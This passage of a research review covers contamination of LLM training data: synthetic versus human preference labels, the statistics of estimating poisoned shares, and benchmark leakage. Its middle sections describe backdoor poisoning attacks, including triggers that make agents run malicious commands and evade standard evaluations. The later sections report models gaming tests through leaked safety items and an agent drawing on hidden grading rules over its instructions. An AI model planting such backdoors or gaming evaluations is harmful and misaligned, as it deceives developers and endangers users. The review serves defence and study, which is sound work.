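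The experiment doesn't show that model authorship caused the change, because the researchers never compared the synthetic documents with human-written ones on the same subject. The filtering result suggests that ordinary web text about AI, most of it presumably written by people, has an effect of its own. The tests are simple two-way choices, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. It is unclear whether the models would act differently in realistic tasks.

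### When model feedback beats human feedback

Model feedback gives better results than human feedback on some tasks, although the discussion so far has treated human judgement as the standard and model judgement as a contaminant. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback at equal cost. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers in each dataset, then applied DPO to the preference pairs. Budgets ran from $100 to $1,000, with an extra tier of $13,000 for human data. They then used gpt-oss-20b, from a different model family, to judge the models' answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers.

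Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget, partly because $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs but only 769 human ones. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, and adding more could hurt performance. For example, Olmo 3 7B's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 tier.

Results kept improving as more human data was added. With 10,000 human pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, which cost an estimated $13,000, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than with any amount of synthetic data. For those two, a human pair was worth more than a synthetic one, though not 130 times more. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human pairs, and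 needed thousands more to recover.

Mixing the two sources at a total cost of $13,000 usually gave worse results than using the better source alone. For Llama on summarisation, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, lower than either source alone. The quality of human data also varied widely. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences scored lower than they had before that training, probably because Reddit votes depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and because forum comments read differently from an assistant's answers.

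These results don't isolate the effect of who judged the training data, since the synthetic datasets also had different prompts and answers. A model also measured success, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the models that made the synthetic data. This evaluator agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the check covered only 50 comparisons per task. Win rates on helpfulness also don't measure whether a model has learned a developer's values on questions where people and chatbots differ.

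### The share or the source

For preference labels, the effect of model use is the product of the share and the disagreement, a(q − p). If a model judges as people do, even a large share is harmless. If it disagrees, the share needed to reverse a pair depends on how divided people are:

| People choose A | Model chooses A | Model-made share that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 90% | Above 2% |
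| 40% | 90% | Above 20% |
| 40% | 60% | Above 50% |
| 40% | 45% | None |
| 10% | 90% | Above 50% |

Reversing one close pair does little harm, but a model that favours the longer or more flattering answer in thousands of them can teach a reward model a preference that people don't have. When labels come from several models with unrelated biases, some of the errors cancel, so getting 20% of the labels from one popular chatbot is worse than getting 4% from each of five dissimilar ones.

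A small share also limits the damage if it is evenly spread. If models made 5% of the labels on every pair, no recorded preference could move by more than five percentage points. This limit doesn't hold if annotators use chatbots mainly for hard questions. A dataset with a 5% share overall might then have a 50% share on medical ethics. To judge the risk, a developer would need to know the share for each type of question and how often the chatbots that annotators likely used disagree with supervised people on it.

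When a model learns to imitate text, the effect can depend on which model wrote the text, even when the model-written share is the same. If the student's own base model wrote a fifth of an instruction dataset, that fifth could transmit traits that the same amount of text from an unrelated model would hardly transmit. Detectors that only separate human from model-written text can't distinguish these cases, so an audit of instruction data would ideally also identify which model wrote each answer.

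## Can the share of poisoned data be estimated?

Nobody has a general method for estimating the share of poisoned text in a large corpus, and probably none exists. An attacker can make planted text resemble the clean text around it, so an analyst can't assume irreducibility. Text from before 2022 can't serve as a control either, because people could plant text on the web long before then. A harmful share can also be thousands of times smaller than the error of the estimators used for model-written text.

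Much of the research concerns *backdoors*, which make a model behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural pattern. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an image classifier answer "tennis ball" whatever else the photograph shows, even if nobody tampered with its training data. Every method of detecting backdoors therefore relies on an assumption, such as that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network or reduce accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

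### Looking for one document in a million

Suppose one document in a million is poisoned. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

If one document in a million is poisoned, an analyst would need to sample about three million documents for a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Estimating the share with a standard error of a fifth of its value would take about 25 million documents, and the analyst would have to recognise each poisoned one.

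In a corpus of 260 million documents, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 260,000 false alarms, or about a thousand for each true one. A person checking one a minute would need more than two years of full-time work.

Correcting the flag rate for false positives doesn't help, because an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate would shift the estimate by a hundred times the true share. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below one in a million, a developer would need to test the detector on about three million documents known to be clean and get no false positives.

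### What an upper limit guarantees

Statisticians have long studied how to draw conclusions from data that an opponent may have altered. The standard framework is Huber's contamination model, from 1964:

F = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

A share ε of the data comes from a distribution Q, which can be anything, and the rest comes from the clean distribution P. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) points out that the data can't determine ε because Q is unrestricted. The aim is instead to learn something about P whatever Q is.

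Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre. A single planted value can move the average as far as the attacker likes, but the median is much harder to move. With a large sample and a small contaminated share, Luo and Gao give a limit on the median's error that holds with 95% probability:

√(2.1π) × (1.36/√n + ε).

With a million observations and a contaminated share of 1%, the error is at most 0.029 standard deviations. More data can't bring this limit below 0.026. An analyst who knows only that the share is at most 1% can put 1% into the formula, and the limit will still hold if the true share is smaller.

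That approach gives a wider interval than necessary when the data are clean. Luo and Gao found a better one, but they also proved that not knowing the share makes even the best possible interval much wider. Going from 10,000 to 100 million observations makes the interval 100 times narrower if the analyst knows the data are clean. If the analyst can only rule out shares above 5%, the same increase narrows the best possible interval by about 30%, even if the data are clean.

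The poisoned share is even harder to estimate in yes-or-no data, such as preference labels. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a sample with 90% zeros and 10% ones. Either a tenth of the clean observations are ones, or all the clean observations are zeros and an attacker added the ones. It is impossible to tell which is true from the sample, however large it is.

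An upper limit on the share still helps. If annotators recorded a preference for answer A at rate r, and at most a fraction ε of the labels are planted, the honest preference lies between

(r − ε)/(1 − ε) and r/(1 − ε).

When r is 55% and ε is 5%, between 52.6% and 57.9% of honest annotators prefer A. That majority is in doubt only if planted labels could make up at least 10% of the total. One-sided results are especially informative. If 10,000 labels all favour B, and fewer than half are planted, the formula of Cho and colleagues gives 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of honest annotators prefer A.

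*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who inspects the dataset and then alters up to a fraction ε of the records. If 55% of the recorded labels favor one response, such an attacker could have reversed the majority by changing just over 5% of all labels.

Some quantities are easier to protect from contamination. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) constructs valid intervals for regression coefficients without any limit on the contaminated share of the data. The intervals need only be about twice as wide when half the data are contaminated. But the method applies when contamination affects only the random noise in the outcomes, and someone who plants a document chooses everything in it.

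Huber's model also has a limitation that matters for backdoors. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains that if the contaminated share is ε, no amount of data can distinguish two clean distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). Two models that write differently only after one rare phrase may be far closer than that. A poisoned share of one in a million can hardly move a median, but if clean text never contains the trigger, every training document that contains it is poisoned, so the model learns its response to the trigger entirely from the attacker.

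### A nearly constant number of documents

Early studies of pretraining attacks measured an attacker's power as the percentage of the data they controlled. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could insert several kinds of backdoor. Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, they would become harder as corpora grew.

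In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, aiming to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

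One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output on 300 test prompts. An increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks ended with increases above 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

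A safety limit based on the share of poisoned data would therefore be unreliable. If a developer accepts any corpus that is less than 0.001% poisoned, the 600-million-parameter model's corpus could contain about 70 poisoned documents of the size used in the study, which is fewer than the number that failed. The corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model could contain about 1,500, six times the number that worked.

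The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. The attack needed a similar number of poisoned examples whether the data included 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

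The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. The pretraining experiments tested simple behaviours, and the researchers measured them before the models were trained further to become assistants. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their pages into a training set.

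### When the share matters too

A harmful behaviour that has to survive later training seems to need much more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts for one trigger and 10.5% for another. With the more effective trigger, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did so on only 13.1% of prompts.

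The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison with the weaker trigger:

| Poisoned share | Approximate number of documents | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the difference between the last two is probably due to chance. Because every corpus was the same size, the experiment can't show whether the share or the count caused the decline. But even 2,500 documents had a measurable effect, and a success rate of 1.4% could matter for an agent with many users.

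Shifts in opinion may depend more on the share of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred one entity over another after attackers promoted it in simulated public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the increases shrank to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. Larger models kept a smaller proportion of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that clean text also discusses the promoted entities and can counteract the poison, but contains little or nothing about a rare trigger.

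General damage to a model also depends on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text is roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share. In the simplest theory, the power is 2, so a tenth of the share would do a hundredth of the damage. This is because a small share moves the model's parameters by a proportional amount, and the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so the damage grows with the square of that movement. In their experiments, the power was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training time.

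### Poisoned preference data

No published audit estimates how much commercial preference data attackers have poisoned. Experiments show only how little poisoned data an attack can need. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs planted a backdoor through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, those shares would be 500 and 300 pairs.

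Random errors do far less harm than targeted ones. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with DPO on data with 10% of its labels randomly flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on clean labels, and a model trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, since flipping 10% of labels at random can do less harm than a few hundred flips chosen by an attacker.

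Relabelling a sample would probably miss an attack of this size. If an auditor disagrees with 25% of honest labels and all poisoned ones, poisoning 0.5% of the data would raise the disagreement rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. With 10,000 relabelled pairs, the standard error is about 0.43 points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the attack from chance even if they knew the normal disagreement rate exactly.

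Testing the reward model may not reveal the poisoning either. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained on poisoned preferences were about as accurate on clean pairs as models trained without them.

The number of annotators removed from one large preference dataset can't serve as an estimate of poisoning. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the dataset's makers removed more than 350 people who had repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. During the main collection phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. Reasons for removal included "active adversarial behavior", but the examples given are copied explanations and suspected use of AI tools, which suggest that people were avoiding work rather than trying to corrupt a model.

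### Planted text in real crawls

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tracked text from tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. The researchers found eight web addresses that Reddit users had said served such text. Common Crawl captured the tools' output from three of them between January and June 2026. The 704 captures contained 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, the maze of nonsense pages described earlier, and 55 from a blogger's home-made maze. The other 14 came from Poison Fountain, which generates text and code with deliberate errors.

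The researchers then ran samples through reproductions of the filters behind three public corpora. The table shows how much each one kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The ordinary pages passed the FineWeb and C4 filters less often than Poison Fountain's text, partly because only 28% of them were in English. A reproduction of the filters that selected training code for StarCoder2, a family of language models for programming, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. That comparison assumes someone uploads the poisoned code to public repositories.

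The poisoned share depends on what counts as poisoned, even for text from a known tool. Three annotators checked 322 Poison Fountain documents and found an error in 68% of them. An analyst who counts every document from the service will therefore get a share almost 1.5 times as large as an analyst who counts only documents with errors.

The single Nepenthes page found in two of FineWeb's crawls fits these rates, because 3% of the 36 captured pages is about one. A random sample would need to include 95% of the documents from those crawls to have a 95% chance of containing that page. The researchers found it because they knew which site to look for, and they used the time of capture to confirm the match.

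The counts are minimums, since the researchers could search only for addresses that someone had disclosed. All three captured sites belonged to the developers of the tools. The researchers didn't train models on the output, so its effect is unknown. The 564 documents outnumber the 250 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but those 250 all paired the same trigger with the same response, while most of the captured pages were unrelated nonsense.

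### Working without an estimate

Developers can reduce the risk without knowing the poisoned share. *Provenance records*, which show where each document came from and when it entered the corpus, let a developer remove everything from a site once it is found to be malicious. Likewise, if 500 annotators contributed equally to a preference dataset and one turns out to be an attacker, the developer can remove that person's 0.2% of the labels and keep the rest.

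*Source limits* cap how much any one site or person can contribute. With a cap of 25 documents per site, an attacker who needs 250 would have to use at least ten sites. The cap also discards clean text from large sites, so developers may prefer to exempt sources they trust. Hu and colleagues likewise suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight.

*Robust training* is meant to limit the influence of any poison that remains. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the K preference pairs with the highest impact on training, or gives them less weight. To choose K, the developer has to guess how many labels an attacker could have flipped. Some honest pairs, especially those on rare subjects, also have a large impact, and the method may discard them.

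Some robust methods for classifiers guarantee that a prediction won't change if the number of poisoned examples stays below a certain count. One approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and takes a majority vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. Each poisoned document can affect only one model, so overturning the result would take at least 200 poisoned documents. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples before accuracy suffers, because many useful patterns occur in few examples. Splitting a pretraining corpus a thousand ways would be impractical for a large language model.

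Ordinary training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Tests of the finished model don't require searching the corpus. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, 2019) describes a test for image classifiers. For every pair of categories, it finds the smallest change that would make the classifier mistake most images of one category for the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. A language model has no short list of categories to compare, so a tester would have to search an enormous number of possible triggers and responses.

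Standard evaluations do not reliably detect poisoning. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. If a model gave harmless answers to a thousand ordinary prompts, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.3%, but we would learn almost nothing about how it responds to prompts containing a trigger.

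Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. A developer can restrict what the agent can do, run it in an isolated environment, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures don't require finding the poisoned documents or guessing the trigger, but they protect only against harmful actions that the checks can recognise or block.

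## How much test material has leaked into training data?

Test leakage is easier to measure than the share of a corpus that is model-written or poisoned, because the analyst knows what to look for. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are public, so anyone with access to a corpus can search it for the test questions without reference samples or an irreducibility assumption. But the analyst needs a rule for deciding when a training document contains a test item, and different rules give very different counts.

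### Counting shared word sequences

The usual method looks for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, that occur in both a test item and a training document. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open pretraining corpus, describes typical steps:

1. Normalise the test items by converting them to lower case, standardising the characters and dropping very common words.
2. List every sequence of 13 words.
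3. Delete sequences that come from exam instructions and other boilerplate, or that also occur in the practice questions published with the test.
4. Scan the corpus for the remaining sequences.

Suppose a test includes the question "Find the value of x such that 3x + 7 = 22." One training document contains "Which number gives 22 when you triple it and add 7?" Another contains "Find the value of x such that the triangle has an area of 40." A search for shared seven-word sequences flags the triangle problem, which is unrelated, and misses the tripling problem, which is the same question reworded. Requiring eight words removes the false match but still misses the paraphrase. A 13-word rule would miss even an exact copy, because the question is too short.

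An eight-token search in *SRPO* (2026) falsely flagged three of the 500 problems in a mathematics test, all because of common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". The result can also depend on the length of the sequence. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) compared 50 Armenian science questions with a model's training data. No question shared an eight-word sequence with the data, but 15 shared a five-word one, apparently because of ordinary scientific phrasing.

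### Counts in recent corpora

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) searched five billion tokens from each of several corpora for 10-grams from 12 benchmarks.

| Corpus | Flagged documents per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-HQ-Synth (rephrased web text) | 312 |
| DCLM (web text) | 365 |
| Cosmopedia (generated text) | 392 |
| FineWeb-Edu, highest-scoring pages | 841 |
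| The same pages, rephrased in four formats | 735 |
| REWIRE (rephrased web text) | About 1,900 |

Some of these matches may not be leaked questions. In DCLM, 68% of the matches came from a test about Wikipedia tables, so many of the flagged documents may contain the tables without the questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared 12 benchmarks with samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. Nine benchmarks had matches for under 0.3% of their items. The other three had more, but the matches were with background passages, not answers.

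In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter rule to a synthetic corpus of science and mathematics text. They flagged a document if it contained at least 60% of an answer or 40% of a passage, then verified the matches. They found 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million, compared with 313 among 39.1 million in Cosmopedia-v2. In all 17, the generating model had repeated a test question word for word. Another 190 matches, with the reading test SQuAD, were false.

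The 313 documents amount to about 11 per billion tokens, far below the 392 per billion that Niklaus and colleagues found in the original Cosmopedia. The corpus versions and benchmarks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the matching rule.

### Which rule finds the leaks?

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared several rules for flagging leakage, using 1,949 test questions and 16 mathematics training sets totaling about 1.67 million problems. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. A pair counted as leakage if the training problem reworded the test problem or gave away its solution. The same problem with different numbers did not count.

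Some rules use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The closer the cosine similarity of two embeddings is to 1, the more alike the texts should be. The table shows results for training sets and questions that Xin had kept separate for a final check.

| Rule | Leaks found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7% | 100% |
| Exact match or shared word sequences | 30% | 70% |
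| The same, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 99% | 16% |
| Mainly a language model's judgement of likely matches | 98% | 98% |

The "leaks found" column covers only pairs that an initial search turned up, so every rule may miss more leaks than the column suggests. Across the full training sets, exact matching would remove 82 problems, the language-model rule 1,314 and the similarity rule 16,067. Reviewers checked 59 of the problems that the similarity rule would remove and found that 52 were not leaks.

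### Semantic duplicates in an open corpus

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used a wider definition. They call a training item a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes a more general problem that the same algorithm solves. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data:

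1. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. They embedded every text and found the closest matches for each test item.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 close matches per test item in each of five datasets.
4. Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that the first model had flagged.

Every problem in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

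The MBPP finding is less alarming than it sounds. MBPP includes tasks such as calculating the volume of a sphere, and one of the duplicates was a short function that does this in another programming language. A corpus for teaching programming could hardly avoid such code. Among the CodeForces duplicates, 63% had a different problem statement but the same algorithm, and only about a quarter were near-copies or paraphrases in the same language.

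The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for models to solve.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower limits, mainly because they searched so little of the pretraining data. If a test item had ten duplicates in that data, a 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. They also checked only the closest matches, and the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Closed corpora are often larger and may contain more rephrased text.

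False positives, by contrast, inflate the estimates. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With 500 texts per problem, even a 1% error rate would give almost every problem at least one false duplicate. The recheck should remove many of these errors. The MBPP result probably holds anyway, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

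### What training on duplicates does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each test and then checking its accuracy on both halves.

| Test | Accuracy before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After semantic duplicates: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
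| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% / 28–37% |
| MBPP | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% |

On MuSR, both halves improved by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy on a related set of detective stories did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark but not at similar tasks. The evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories throughout. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%.

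The gain on the other half of MuSR can't come from having seen those mysteries. Training on new mysteries of the same kind might have helped just as much, especially since a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from. Training on the texts with the most similar embeddings gave almost no benefit, but the corpus contained no MuSR-like problems, so this comparison doesn't show whether new mysteries would have helped as much.

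In a further experiment, the researchers aimed for a realistic amount of leakage by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than versions trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version without duplicates got worse during the second half of training.

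However, the amount may not be realistic, because it rests on an estimate that four in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. Elsewhere, the paper puts the number of duplicates at tens to a hundred among roughly 350 million texts, or at most one in 3.5 million. The lower figure may include only duplicates found among the texts that were checked. Either way, a rate for elementary programming problems is a poor guide to murder mysteries, which had no duplicates.

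### A small share of the corpus, a large share of the test

*FLUX* (2026) found that 243 of about 62 million documents, or about four in a million, overlapped with nine benchmarks. Yet those documents matched 517 test items, including 322 from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If all 322 are in MMLU's main test set of 14,042 questions, 2.3% of that set had leaked.

The share of the test determines how much a score can rise. Let L be the fraction of questions that leaked, q the model's accuracy on those questions, and p its accuracy on the rest. The score is then

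(1 − L)p + Lq = p + L(q − p).

If p is 60% and q is 95%, leakage of 2.3% adds 0.8 points and leakage of 50% adds 17.5 points. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, although a model is more likely to remember an item that occurs many times.

Counts of flagged documents, such as those of Niklaus and colleagues, aren't enough to determine L, because the 365 flagged documents per billion tokens in DCLM could contain hundreds of different questions or many copies of a few. A useful audit would list the test items found and the number of copies of each.

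### When the corpus is closed

If developers don't publish their training data, outsiders have to look for leakage in the model's behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

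Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. In one case it copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

These results are strong evidence of leakage, but they don't show how much leakage raised the scores. Marking every leaked item wrong cuts ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6% to 14.2%. But only 14.6% of the questions weren't counted as leaked, and ERNIE answered about 97% of those correctly. It may be good at the test, or it may have seen those questions in training without reciting them.

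For the same reason, a model that recites none of a test may still have trained on it, especially on a paraphrased version. False positives are also possible. All four models "reproduced" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, probably because its questions come in nearly identical pairs and a model can produce one by slightly changing the other.

Other methods check whether test items are unusually predictable to a model, but ordinary or simple text is predictable too. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that tests for whether a particular item was in the pretraining data barely work. Its method looks for traces of a whole benchmark in a model's internal activity. This requires a comparable set of unseen questions, which most benchmarks lack, and a developer could deliberately remove the traces.

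### Leakage through synthetic data

Deliberately generated synthetic data can spread test questions in forms that word matching won't find, because a model that rephrases a web page may keep a question but change its wording. Niklaus and colleagues have a model turn web pages into mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials, so one page containing a test question could produce four reworded copies.

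They cite the fall from 841 to 735 flagged documents per billion tokens as evidence that rephrasing doesn't increase leakage. But rephrasing could lower the count even if every leaked question remained in different words. Checking the source pages before rephrasing them would be more reliable, because the original wording is still there to match.

A test can also influence synthetic data even if none of its questions are copied. *IndustryLLM* (2026) removed exact copies of a procurement benchmark from its training data, but used the model's errors on that benchmark to decide what data to make next. The paper therefore stopped treating the benchmark as a blind test.

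### Tests of aligned behaviour

Leakage can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in general, but 80% of a safety test leaked into its training data and it learned to refuse those requests. It will comply with only 2% of the requests in the test.

Overlap doesn't always inflate a safety score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a filter for harmful prompts. In one safety test, 21.3% of the prompts overlapped with the training data, but removing the exact matches barely changed the filter's score.

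Memory of a test can also override instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested the coding agent Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 tasks whose grading rules were partly hidden. In nine of them, the agent appeared to mention a hidden rule that was not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. The paper also describes an earlier study in which researchers changed a task to contradict a rule the model remembered. The model kept following the old rule, which would have counted as success on the original test.

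Keeping some test items out of training may not be enough to detect leakage. If the MuSR result also holds for safety tests, training on duplicates of half the items would improve results on the other half without improving behaviour elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues tested only puzzles and programming, so this is a conjecture. To check it, a developer would need a second test of the same behaviour, written independently and kept private.
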